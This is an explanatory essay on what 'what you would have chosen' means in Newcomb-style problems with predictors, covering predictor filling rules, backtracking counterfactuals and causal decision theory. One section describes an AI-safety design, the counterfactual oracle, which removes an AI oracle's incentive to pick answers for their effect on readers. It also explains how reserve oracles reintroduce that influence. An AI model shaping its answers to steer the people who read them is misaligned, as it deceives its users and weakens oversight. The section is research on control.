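# What a Predicted Agent "Would Have Chosen": The Meaning of Counterfactuals About Choice When the Choice Is Predicted

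## What "you were going to choose" can mean

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose among acts. In it, someone predicts which of two acts an agent will choose, and acts on that prediction before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Philosophers have since devised many other problems with a predictor of this kind. Most of them rely on phrases such as "what you were going to choose" or "what you would do", which are less clear than they look.

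Usually, the predictor is clearly forecasting the act that the agent performs a little later. But in some of these problems, before choosing, the agent can see what the predictor has done and may choose differently because of it. It is then hard to say which choice the predictor was trying to forecast.

### Newcomb's problem and its see-through version

The agent faces an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, the predictor put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows this setup but, as *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) spells out, does not know which forecast the predictor made.

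Versions differ in how accurate the predictor is. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), it has been right in 99% of past cases. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) leaves perfect predictors aside because he does not see how one could exist in the real world, and he works mostly with only fairly accurate ones.

Nozick gave a plausible argument for each act in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (Gardner 1974), a magazine column that Gardner handed over to him. People who take only the closed box almost certainly get $1 million, and people who take both almost certainly get $1,000, which favours one-boxing. But the million is already in the closed box or it is not, and either way the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 favoured taking only the closed box and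 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen called the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five recommended cheating, and four held that such a predictor could not exist.

Some of those readers said their answer would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it did so before they began to think about the problem, they would take both boxes, since their thinking could no longer affect the forecast. If it did so afterwards, they would try hard to settle on one box, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick commented that they gave the predictor too little credit. These readers seem to have taken "what you were going to choose" to mean the intention an agent has when the predictor looks. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor forecasts the final act, including any last-minute switch.

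Neal allows that participants may think again after the predictor has filled the boxes, and may reach a different conclusion from the one they walked in with. He rejects a view he finds in the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, that the decision already exists when the predictor examines someone, even if that person has never considered the question. An agent who plans to toss a coin may also not yet be "going to choose" anything in particular. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to leave the choice to chance. Neal thinks this restriction is unmotivated, since people often randomise sensibly in games.

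In the see-through version, the closed box has glass walls, so the agent knows before choosing whether the million is there. Sources word the predictor's rule for this version differently. In Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a demon fills the box if she has predicted that the participant one-boxes. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the predictor fills it if it forecast that you would one-box "upon seeing it", meaning the million. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, also has the predictor forecast what an agent would do on facing a visibly full box. This added condition determines whether the predictor can forecast correctly at all.

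### Counterfactuals and backtracking

A claim about "what you would do" is a counterfactual, a statement of what would be true if some condition held, which it may not. An example is "if you took both boxes, the closed box would be empty". Gallow explains in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that when the if-clause is false, we have to suppose that some part of the world is different and then work out what else would have to change with it. There are usually several ways to do this, because we can keep different things as they are.

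Gallow illustrates the point with a conversation from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Two people stand on top of a tall building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, she would die, because they are so high up. She protests that she has no death wish, so if she were to jump, there would be a net and she would live. Neither seems to have said anything false, yet they draw opposite conclusions from the same supposition. Gallow assumes that a supposition that could be true never supports both a conclusion and its denial.

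The standard solution is to accept that the two speakers are making different claims. The first held fixed that there was no net and asked what a jump would lead to. The second held fixed her wish to live and asked what would have had to happen for her to jump. Her claim is a *backtracking counterfactual*, one that lets earlier events differ to explain how the supposed event came about. In this case, someone would have had to put up a net before she jumped. Gallow contrasts it with what he calls a causal counterfactual, which holds fixed everything the supposed event does not causally influence. Jackson himself instead thought that the second speaker had confused two kinds of conditional, and that what she said is false if taken as a counterfactual.

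The same two ways of talking apply to the boxes. Suppose an agent took only the closed box and found the million. A friend might say that she would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both, which is like the remark about the fall. The agent might answer that if she had been about to take both, the predictor would have noticed and she would have had $1,000, which is like the remark about the net.

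Philosophers disagree about how natural her answer is. Schwarz imagines that you are facing a box you can see is empty. He thinks that, by the normal rules of English, if you took only that box, you would get an empty box. He grants, crediting the philosopher Terence Horgan, that a backtracking reading, on which you would get a million, can become available when the predictor is highly reliable. When the predictor is less reliable, he finds the first reading much more prominent. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, endorse backtracking outright. They argue that for a rational person to have chosen differently, the causes of her choice would have had to be different, and the predictor would have detected the difference.

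### Four readings

"What you would choose" might mean what you would choose if there had been no prediction, what you would choose with the prediction held fixed, or something else.

The *no-prediction reading* takes the first option. The phrase means what the agent would choose if nobody had made a prediction, or if the prediction had no effect on the agent. A case from Viger and colleagues gives an idea of such a choice. A contestant falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom nobody has examined goes on in her place. The friend faces the same boxes, but their contents don't depend on any prediction about the friend.

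On the *fixed-prediction reading*, we keep the prediction that the predictor actually made and vary the choice. If the prediction was right, supposing a different choice means supposing that the prediction was wrong. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) attributes this way of thinking to people who take both boxes. They hold that the prediction is in the past and would be the same whatever they chose, and that even a correct prediction could have been wrong. According to the essay *Decision theory*, applying this reading to a causal diagram of the problem means letting only the act vary, which requires giving the prediction a probability that does not depend on the act.

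On the *matching-prediction reading*, if the agent had chosen otherwise, the predictor would have predicted that choice instead. Fourny and colleagues attribute this reading to people who take one box. They insist that the choice does not change the past. The claim is about which choices occur with which predictions across the possibilities we consider, and they think two events can depend on each other in this sense without either causing the other.

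In his column, Nozick set out the same four payoffs twice, once under the headings "full" and "empty" and once under "right" and "wrong". The two tables show the contrast between holding the prediction fixed and letting it match the choice, although he did not put it in these terms.

| | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
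| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Each column compares the two acts while the condition in its heading stays the same. The columns "closed box full" and "closed box empty" hold the prediction fixed, and in each, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In the column "prediction right", the prediction changes to match the act, so taking one box pays $999,000 more. Both camps get these sums right, and their theories of expected utility determine how much weight to give each column.

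Whether a perfect predictor settles the matter in favour of matching depends on what "perfect" means. *Counterfactuals as a matter of social convention* compares two ways of introducing Omega, a common name for the predictor in these problems. We might learn that Omega is a perfect predictor, which suggests that it predicts correctly whatever you choose. Or we might learn from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly, which could be a fact about only the choice you will actually make. Even if a predictor is right in every case that occurs, that doesn't settle what it would have forecast in a case that did not occur.

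The *response-to-input reading* treats the agent as having a decision procedure that takes in a description of a situation and returns an act. The choice is whatever act the procedure returns for a given input, whether or not the situation described could occur. The wiki entry *Perfect Predictor* suggests this reading for situations that contradict themselves. We may have no idea what an agent would do in such a situation, but we can still say how the agent would respond to an input that represents it. Similarly, a person can read a forged letter and react to it, although the events in the letter never took place.

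The matching-prediction and response-to-input readings are two ways of filling in "something else", and there may be others. On the matching-prediction reading, we start with a choice the agent did not make and adjust the past to fit it, whereas on the response-to-input reading, we start with an input and find the choice that goes with it.

### Four agents and three filling rules

A lot can depend on this when the boxes are see-through. A *policy* specifies what an agent does for each input it might receive. Here there are two inputs, a full closed box and an empty one, and two acts, so there are four policies if we leave out agents that choose at random. A one-boxer takes one box whatever it sees, and a two-boxer takes both. A follower takes one box if the closed box is full and both if it is empty, and so does whatever the predictor seems to have forecast. A contrarian does the reverse.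 Viger and colleagues discuss the same four and call the follower a "cooperative responder" and the contrarian a "defier".

Now let the predictor know each policy perfectly, and give it one of three rules for filling the closed box:

- Rule A: fill the box if the agent would take one box on seeing it full.
- Rule B: fill the box if the agent will in fact take one box.
- Rule C: fill the box if the agent would take one box had there been no prediction.

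| Agent | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | full, wins $1,000,000 | full, wins $1,000,000 | cannot tell |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | empty, wins $1,000 | empty, wins $1,000 | cannot tell |
| Follower | takes one | takes both | full, wins $1,000,000 | either full, wins $1,000,000, or empty, wins $1,000 | cannot tell |
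| Contrarian | takes both | takes one | empty, wins nothing | no consistent outcome | cannot tell |

Rule A gives an answer for every agent, because the predictor needs only the column for a full box. The contrarian is the odd case. It would take both boxes on seeing a million, so the predictor leaves the closed box empty, and the contrarian then takes only that box and gets nothing. Although the predictor left the box empty for an agent who took one box, it made no mistake under Rule A, because it forecast what the contrarian would do on seeing a full box, and the contrarian saw an empty one.

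This makes the predictor's record hard to check. Arbital notes that Omega's success rate comes from the players who saw a full box, all of whom took only that box. Some players who saw an empty box were indignant, presumably because they believed they would have left the $1,000 alone. Arbital answers that they are probably wrong about themselves, given Omega's accuracy in the cases anyone can test. That inference is fair if Omega's method works equally well on both groups, but the games people have played cannot show that it does.

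Rule A also depends on a choice of input, which could have been different. Suppose the predictor filled the box if the agent would take only that box on seeing it *empty*. With their policies unchanged, the contrarian would find a million dollars, take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000, while the follower would get $1,000.

Rule B looks like the plainest of the three, since it is the rule of the original problem word for word. The difficulty is that the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting, so the predictor needs a forecast that will still be true once the agent has responded to it. A little notation makes the difference from Rule A exact. Write *f*(*s*) for the act that the agent performs on seeing the closed box in state *s*, and let *g* turn an act into the state that goes with it, so that *g*(one) is "full" and *g*(both) is "empty". Under Rule A the predictor simply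 puts the box into the state *g*(*f*(full)). Under Rule B it has to find a state that satisfies

*s* = *g*(*f*(*s*)).

For the one-boxer, the right-hand side is "full" whatever *s* is, so "full" is the only solution. Likewise, "empty" is the only solution for the two-boxer. For the follower, the right-hand side always equals *s*, so both states are solutions. For the contrarian, it is always the opposite of *s*, so there is no solution.

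Even a predictor that knows the contrarian's policy completely cannot make a true forecast and act on it where the contrarian can see. With the follower, any forecast it acts on this way comes true, so Rule B does not determine what it should do. As Viger and colleagues put it, the predictor gets to choose what the follower wins, and if it chooses at random, the follower finds the million half the time. Neal observes that in the see-through version, unlike the standard problem, the prediction has a causal effect on the choice.

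It is less obvious what to conclude about Rule B. Viger and colleagues hold that contrarians make the see-through version inconsistent with the original problem's 99% success rate, and Neal calls such scenarios "not entirely coherent". Arbital concludes only that no predictor can follow the rule for every possible agent, which is all that the contrarian's row establishes. If no contrarians play, Rule B never fails in this way, and if only a few do, the predictor can still be right about nearly everyone, as Viger and colleagues allow in a footnote. Followers would still be a problem, because two predictions are self-consistent for them, meaning that either would come true once the agent responded to it. The rule needs a supplement to say which one the predictor should make.

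Rule C fails because the table doesn't show what the agents do when there has been no prediction. It records only what they do when they see a box that a predictor has filled or left empty. We can't infer the missing choice even for the one-boxer, which may take one box only because it believes that a predictor rewards people who do. Without a predictor, it might well take the extra $1,000.

It is also unclear what the missing column should describe. Without a prediction, the contents of the closed box might have depended on a coin toss or, as with the substitute contestant, on a forecast about somebody else. There might also have been no boxes. If a coin toss decides and the walls are still glass, a follower may take one box after heads and both after tails, so Rule C would again have no single answer to use. Once somebody has described the situation and filled in the column, the predictor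 can apply Rule C as mechanically as Rule A.

### Forecasting what will happen and what would happen

Rule B requires a *straight* predictor, which forecasts what will happen. Rules A and C each require a *counterfactual* predictor, which forecasts what would happen in a situation that may not arise.

In the original problem the distinction hardly matters. The agent sees the same closed box whether or not there is a million inside, so its policy covers only one input. A forecast of what the agent will do is therefore also a forecast of how it would respond to a closed box. This may be why the original phrasing, which refers only to what you will choose, caused so little trouble. The distinction starts to matter when the agent can see some effect of a straight predictor's forecast before acting.

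A counterfactual predictor escapes the circle because its forecast is about a situation fixed in advance. Sometimes that situation comes about. Under Rule A, the one-boxer and the follower see a full box, and anyone watching can check the forecast against what they do. If the predictor makes no mistakes, the two-boxer and the contrarian never see a full box, so the forecast that decides what they win is about a choice they never get to make. Under Rule C, this is true of every player, since the predictor has made a forecast about each of them.

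## Leaving the prediction out

On the no-prediction reading, "what you were going to choose" concerns the agent apart from any forecast. The phrase may report a plan or tendency that the agent had before the predictor made a forecast, and which the agent may later abandon. Or it may be a counterfactual about what the agent would have chosen if nobody had made the forecast or the agent had never heard it. These can differ, since an agent may plan on Monday to take one box but take both on Tuesday, with or without a forecast.

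### Plans and tendencies

English speakers often say that something was going to happen and then did not. The philosopher Peter Geach took this literally in *Providence and Evil* (1977), and *Geachianism* (Todd 2011) develops and defends his view. In one of Geach's examples, a plane was going to crash into the sea until the pilot's prompt action prevented it. In another, before his operation Johnny was going to bleed to death, and afterwards he was not. Geach concluded that the future itself can change, so that "It will happen" may be true at noon and false at one o'clock, before the event was due.

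Geach's argument rests on the idea that people can prevent only what was going to happen. An obvious reply is that the plane was going to crash unless somebody prevented it, not going to crash outright. Geach answered that this reply uses prevention to explain "going to", when we need "going to" to explain prevention. The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig tried to break the circle by defining prevention with a counterfactual. Roughly, one event prevents another if it is enough to stop the other from happening, and the other would have happened without it.

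Todd objects that this makes prevention far too common. Most people in Los Angeles went to bed at the usual hour last night. If they had stayed up, drowsy drivers would have crashed today, but it would be odd to say that going to bed prevented those crashes. Geach can explain why, because the crashes were never going to happen. Geach's account has trouble with a worker who slips off a skyscraper and lands in a safety net that was there all along. The net seems to have prevented his death, although he was never going to die. Todd replies that Geach's account covers only events that prevent other events, and a net is not an event.

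Suppose an agent firmly intends at noon to take one box, changes her mind at one o'clock and takes both boxes at two. On Geach's view, a predictor who said at noon that she would take one box may have spoken truly at the time. J. J. C. Smart, whom Todd quotes, held that whatever a person brings about is the future and that nothing else ever was the future. On his view, the forecast was already false at noon. Kvanvig said the onlookers had good reason to expect Johnny to die but were mistaken, and he could say the same of this predictor. All three could accept that a predictor might have detected her intention at noon. According to Todd, the other philosophers who have discussed Geach's view take "going to happen" to mean a present tendency of this kind, although Todd thinks a defender of the view could do without tendencies.

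Some linguistic work supports the idea that "going to" describes how things already stand. Copley, in *Aspect, Scope, and Future Conditionals*, argues that "be going to" combines a future element with something like the progressive, the form in "she is crossing the road". Her main example is a mechanic's billboard that read "We'll change your oil in Madera". This is an offer, which implies that the mechanic will leave your oil alone if you prefer. "We're going to change your oil in Madera" would have sounded like bullying, as if the mechanic had decided without asking and would change your oil anyway. Brisard, in *Be going to*, similarly describes the future that the phrase expresses as "non-given yet present".

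The progressive can also be true of an event that is never completed. For example, a woman was crossing the road even if a bus stopped her halfway. *The progressive in modal semantics* (Portner 1998) describes the most influential formal account of this, by the linguist David Dowty, which uses "inertia worlds", the possible worlds in which whatever is going on at the time continues normally. If we apply the same idea to "going to", we get the tendency sense, in which "the agent was going to take one box at noon" means that she would have done so if things had continued normally. Copley's simplified formula is stricter because it requires the event to follow in every world that branches off from ours around the time in question. Those worlds include our own, so an agent who "was going to" take one box in this sense did take one.

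Plans and tendencies can also conflict. In *Futures*, her work on sentences such as "we leave tomorrow", Copley distinguishes two grounds for confidence about the future. Either someone who can settle the matter has committed to it, or it follows from features of the world that are not accidental. An agent may have committed herself to taking one box and still be someone who always gives in at the last moment and takes both. So even in the tendency sense, what she was going to choose depends on whether the question is about her plan or her habits.

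### Reading character and forecasting acts

A predictor that detects tendencies may be very accurate without forecasting the act. Suppose that Ruth takes both boxes 99 times in 100 and takes one box only on a rare impulse. One predictor recognises from her character that she is a two-boxer, so it always leaves the closed box empty. Another looks for whatever sets off the impulse and, whichever act she is about to perform, forecasts it correctly 90% of the time.

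| | Predictor that reads character | Predictor that forecasts the act |
|---|---|---|
| How often it is right about Ruth | 99% | 90% |
| Chance of a full box when she takes one | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of a full box when she takes both | 0% | 10% |
| Her average winnings when she takes one | $0 | $900,000 |
| Her average winnings when she takes both | $1,000 | $101,000 |

The character-reader has the better record, but its forecasts give Ruth no reason to take only one box. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how well things can be expected to go, given that the agent performs it. By this standard, one-boxing is usually the better choice in Newcomb's problem. But even by this standard, Ruth should take both boxes if she knows that the predictor reads only her character. She therefore needs to know whether the predictor would also be right when she acts out of character, and she can't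 learn that from a success rate such as 99%.

Some of Nozick's readers hoped to settle on one box and switch to both at the last minute. This might have worked against a predictor who judged them by their character, unless they were known for switching, in which case the predictor could have allowed for it.

The tendency sense involves no circle, because the predictor examines the agent before there is any forecast for her to react to. However, she may already know that a predictor will examine her, and may have decided to take one box for that reason. Her plan then depends a good deal on her expecting a forecast, though not on which forecast is made.

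### Forecasts that nobody hears

Philosophers of science have long compared what happened after a forecast with what would have happened without it. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, quotes a standard case from a 1963 paper by the philosopher Roger Buck. An economist predicts a wheat surplus and a sharp fall in the price. Farmers believe the forecast and use so much of their land for other things that there is no surplus, and perhaps the price even rises a little.

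Buck called such a prediction "reflexive" and set four conditions:

- Its truth or falsity would have been different if it had been private instead of public, or the reverse.
- Its being public or private was causally necessary for people to hold the beliefs that made the difference.
- People believed it and acted on it, or would have done so if they had heard it.
- Something about its publication, or the effects of that, was abnormal or unexpected.

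The first condition is the comparison that the no-prediction reading needs. George Romanos proposed a simpler definition in 1973, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, takes Romanos to mean that spreading the prediction must be enough to produce the outcome. He imagines an economist with worthless theories who announces that a sound bank will soon collapse. The customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses. If the bank had been about to fail anyway, the announcement might still have been enough to bring it down, but we would not say the forecast had fulfilled itself. Kopec therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* only if spreading it is enough to make it true when it would otherwise have been false, or false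 when it would otherwise have been true.

Kopec thinks this definition is still too narrow, because it leaves out cases that involve chance. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes among the people who have decided, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. If nobody hears a forecast, Jones wins only if all ten coins go his way, a chance of 1 in 1,024. Now suppose a televised forecast that Jones will win brings out 18 more people to vote for him. Jones then leads by nine, and Smith wins only if he gets all ten coins. The forecast has raised Jones's chance from about 0.1% to 99.9%, but it is not strongly reflexive, because it does not guarantee that he wins. Kopec calls a prediction *weakly reflexive* if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event.

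In the see-through version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the box holds the million, which in effect publishes the forecast. When a follower sees the million and takes one box, the forecast has come true. Whether it was self-fulfilling depends on what the follower would have done without seeing it. Kopec shows that if publishing a forecast is enough to make it come true, its success is no evidence for the theory behind it. So a predictor that used Rule B, which fills the box if the agent will in fact take only one box, and met only followers could have a perfect record without understanding any of them.

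Harel objects that scientists cannot measure what would have happened if a prediction had stayed private. He instead compares two forecasts of the same quantity, made from the same theory but for different times. The theory is self-defeating if the earlier forecast was true, the later one was false, and people's belief in the later one led them to react in a way that made it false. This gives scientists something to observe, but other things may also have changed between the two dates. To show that the reaction made the later forecast false, we still seem to have to ask what would have happened without the reaction.

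### An oracle whose answers may be erased

Another way to find out what happens without a forecast is to withhold forecasts at random. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build this into a design for an AI "oracle", a system that does nothing but answer questions. They worry that a capable oracle would choose answers for their effect on the people who read them. Their *counterfactual oracle* gets no reward for doing so. It works as follows:

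1. Someone asks for the future value of a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit, and the oracle produces an answer *o*.
2. With some small probability, a random event *E* erases the answer.
3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system keeps a record of it, waits for the true value of *F* and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

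The reward must follow a *proper scoring rule*, under which an honest forecast of the expected value earns the best score on average. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle's expected reward is then

P(*E*) × 𝔼[−(*F* − *o*)² | *E*],

where P(*E*) is the probability of an erasure and 𝔼[… | *E*] is an average over the cases in which one happens. Since nobody reads the answer in those cases, *F* does not depend on *o*, and the best answer is *o* = 𝔼[*F* | *E*]. Making erasures rarer shrinks the expected reward but leaves the best answer the same. On most occasions, people therefore read a forecast of a world in which nobody reads it.

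Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the forecasts were erased unread, profits ranged from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of the profit it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the ones people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and, once people read it, earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true if people had read it, but the training did not reward the network for finding that number.

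The question must still have an answer when the oracle's prediction is erased. For example, a prediction about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if somebody tries the treatment even after an erasure. In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model. According to the same paper, someone might want such a forecast when asking about future risks, in the hope of proving the answer wrong by acting on it.

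Random erasure also partly answers Harel's objection. The erased cases really happen, so we can compare them with the others, much as in a controlled trial. When people have read the answer on a particular occasion, we still cannot observe what would have happened if they had not.

### Avoiding the circle

The best argument for the no-prediction reading is that it avoids the circle in Rule B, where the state of the box, *s*, appears on both sides of *s* = *g*(*f*(*s*)). Let *c* be the act the agent would perform without a prediction. The predictor then only has to set *s* = *g*(*c*). If *c* is a definite act that does not depend on *s*, there is exactly one solution, even for a contrarian.

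Leaving the prediction out also means the predictor doesn't have to choose between forecasts, even though several different ones may each come true once people hear them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, gives the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. Prices rise if it forecasts a rise, because people buy, and fall if it forecasts a fall, because people sell. An oracle that ignored its own effect on the market would have only one forecast to give.

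The argument works only if we have left out every prediction that matters. After the first oracle's answer is erased, people still want an answer and may put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. The first oracle would then forecast a world where its own answer is erased but people probably read the second oracle's answer, which is not the world they wanted it to describe.

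Asking twice is not always harmful. *What is the risk of asking a counterfactual oracle* describes someone who will succeed unless an oracle tells him that he will fail. The second oracle predicts success because it is scored on cases where he reads neither answer. He then succeeds.

The fictional companies fare worse. One of them would earn 6 if nobody read a forecast. Suppose that after an erasure people turn to a second oracle and almost always get to read its answer. The second oracle predicts 6, so the company earns 7.8, and the first oracle learns to predict about 7.8. With a third oracle in reserve, the first learns to predict about 8.9. The reserve oracles thus bring the circularity back, and as more are added, the first oracle's answer gets closer to 10.5, the forecast that would have come true if people had read it.

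Removing the oracle altogether may not help. Rubi and Johannes point out that people in a world without it would have a reason to build one. A world where nobody can build any oracle may be too different from ours to be informative. They also suggest replacing the oracle with a simpler forecaster that gives fixed answers, but the result then depends on those answers. Leaving out only one's own forecast doesn't help either if others are publishing theirs. If two firms each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about the price of semiconductors, each oracle has to allow for the other's answer.

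### The world that the answer describes

Even a definite answer may describe the wrong situation. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that if a forecast assumes you will never learn the answer, that assumption is false once you have read it. If the outcome depends on what you believe, the forecast then describes a different situation from the one you are in.

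How much it matters to leave the prediction out depends on what you want to know. A wheat grower whose neighbours have read the same forecast needs to know what the price will be after they react. But a government deciding whether to pay growers to switch crops may well want to know what would happen if nobody reacted to the forecast.

An oracle can also forecast its own influence even though that influence plays no part in its training. The predictor in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of its published answers never count for or against it in training. It may still forecast those effects. The counterfactual oracle also gets no reward for its influence, but it describes a world without that influence.

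In Newcomb's problem, what the agent would have chosen without the prediction depends on what else we remove along with it. If we suppose only that the agent in the transparent version cannot see what the predictor did, we are back to the original problem, where the box is opaque. We could instead suppose that a coin toss decided whether the box was filled. An agent who takes one box only because a predictor rewards it will still take one if she doesn't know about the coin, but she will take both if she does.

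This last version fits the phrase "if there had been no prediction" naturally, but the choice an agent would make in it cannot be what the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts. Nearly everyone would take both boxes if they knew a coin had decided the contents. A predictor that relied on that choice would leave the closed box empty for nearly everyone, including people who in fact take only that box. In Newcomb's problem, those people almost always find the million. To keep that result while leaving out the forecast, the agent would at least have to believe that someone had made one.

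## Holding the prediction fixed

Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. The agent's choice now cannot change a prediction already made, so causal decision theorists hold the prediction fixed. When they ask what would happen if the agent took both boxes instead of one, they change only her act and its effects.

### The formula

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first came out in 1978, start from the thought that anyone weighing a major decision should ask, about each act, what would happen if she performed it. Often she can't be sure of the answer, so she weighs the possible outcomes by her confidence that each would result:

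*U*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*A* □→ *O*) × *V*(*O*).

Here *U*(*A*) is the utility of the act *A*, the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, and *V*(*O*) is the value the agent places on an outcome. *A* □→ *O* means "if *A* were done, *O* would result", and *C* is her credence, or degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Evidential decision theory uses the same formula but replaces *C*(*A* □→ *O*) with *C*(*O* | *A*), her credence in the outcome given that she performs the act.

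In Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the agent's credence that the closed box is full. Counting value in dollars, we get

*U*(one box) = *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*,

*U*(both boxes) = *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000.

The result depends on using the same *p* in both lines. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, justify this on the grounds that the agent knows her choice does not causally affect the sum in the closed box. "If I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" and "if I took both, I would get $1,001,000" are then both true exactly when the box is full, so she should be equally confident of each.

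The agent's credence *p* may still depend on what she expects to do. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever act she performs.

| Agent's credence that she will take one box | *p* | Utility of one box | Utility of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | 990,000 | 991,000 |

As she becomes more confident that she will take one box, both utilities rise by the same amount, so the gap stays at 1,000. An evidential decision theorist instead compares the bottom row's figure for taking one box, 990,000, with the top row's figure for taking both, 11,000.

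Causal decision theorists can accept that a choice is evidence about the prediction. Some critics have thought they deny this, which Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, calls a misunderstanding. A causal decision theorist who sees herself reaching for both boxes should conclude that the closed box is probably empty, but she thinks it would also have been empty if she had reached for it alone.

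### Why the past stays as it is

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of why we normally hold the past fixed when we suppose that the present is different. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he grants that people sometimes backtrack, as the speaker on the tall building did in saying that there would be a net.

Lewis thinks counterfactuals are vague and that context determines how we interpret them. We may accept her argument that there would have been a net while she is making it, but we soon go back to assuming that there was no net. Lewis calls this usual interpretation the "standard resolution" of their vagueness. He also notes that backtracking tends to come with special grammar, as in "there would *have to have been* a net".

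Lewis explains the standard resolution by comparing possible worlds. "If *A* were so, *C* would be so" is true if some world where *A* and *C* are both true is more similar to ours, overall, than any world where *A* is true and *C* is false. It is hard to say which similarities count. We think that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, and the button was in perfect working order, there would have been a nuclear war, even though a world where the signal failed would look much more like ours.

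Lewis considers four worlds where Nixon presses the button, and assumes for the sake of argument that our laws of nature are deterministic:

- The world matches ours exactly until just before the press. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws, and war follows.
- Nothing ever breaks our laws, so the world differs from ours throughout its past.
- Neurons fire as in the first world, but a second small violation stops the signal. There is no war, though Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and the click is on tape.
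- A huge violation stops the signal and also wipes out every trace of the press, so that the world matches ours exactly again.

To get the right answer about the war, the first world has to count as the closest. Lewis therefore ranks the respects of similarity as follows:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly.
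3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, even in matters we care about greatly.

Lewis calls the violations "miracles", meaning that the firing of the extra neurons violates the laws of *our* world. Those laws are not strictly laws of the world where the neurons fire, so no world breaks its own laws.

We can apply the ranking to an agent who took one box and found the million. In one world, everything matches ours until just before her choice, when a small miracle leads her to take both boxes. The prediction was made during the matching period, so the box is full and she gets $1,001,000. In another, a small miracle the day before turns her into a two-boxer, the predictor notices, and she gets $1,000. Each world needs one small miracle, but the first matches ours for a day longer, so it is closer. The ranking gives no separate weight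 to the predictor's accuracy. Even if it were a law of nature that this predictor is right, a single wrong forecast would seem to be only a small violation, which counts for less than a longer match.

Lewis allowed that the past might depend on the present in stories of time travel and precognition, so a predictor who literally saw the agent's future choice might be an exception to his view that the past is independent of the present. Elga makes a more damaging criticism in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*. He argues from the physics of irreversible processes that Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present in many ordinary cases. If he is right, causal decision theorists need another reason to hold the prediction fixed.

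One option is to stipulate that the conditional holds the prediction fixed. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that English conditionals always hold the past fixed, but allows Gibbard and Harper to stipulate what the conditional in their formula means. Defenders of two-boxing must then argue that the stipulated conditional is the one that should guide a choice, and can no longer appeal to what English speakers would say about the boxes.

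### Good news that does no good

Gallow replaces the arrow in the formula with a function that he calls "would". It takes a world and an act, and returns the worlds that might result if the agent performed that act there, each with a probability. For example, given a world where you leave a fair coin alone and the act of flipping it, the function assigns probability one half to a world where the coin lands heads and one half to a world where it lands tails. To find the utility of an act, we work out how good things would be if the agent performed it at each world, then average the results, weighting each world by her ordinary credence in it.

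He applies the function to a case he calls No Difference. You may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Each box contains $100 if a very reliable predictor forecast yesterday that you would take Lefty, and $10 if the forecast was Righty. In the table, "100, Lefty" stands for a world where each box contains $100 and you take Lefty.

| Actual world | If you took Lefty | If you took Righty | Your winnings in either case |
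|---|---|---|---|
| 100, Lefty | 100, Lefty | 100, Righty | $100 |
| 100, Righty | 100, Lefty | 100, Righty | $100 |
| 10, Lefty | 10, Lefty | 10, Righty | $10 |
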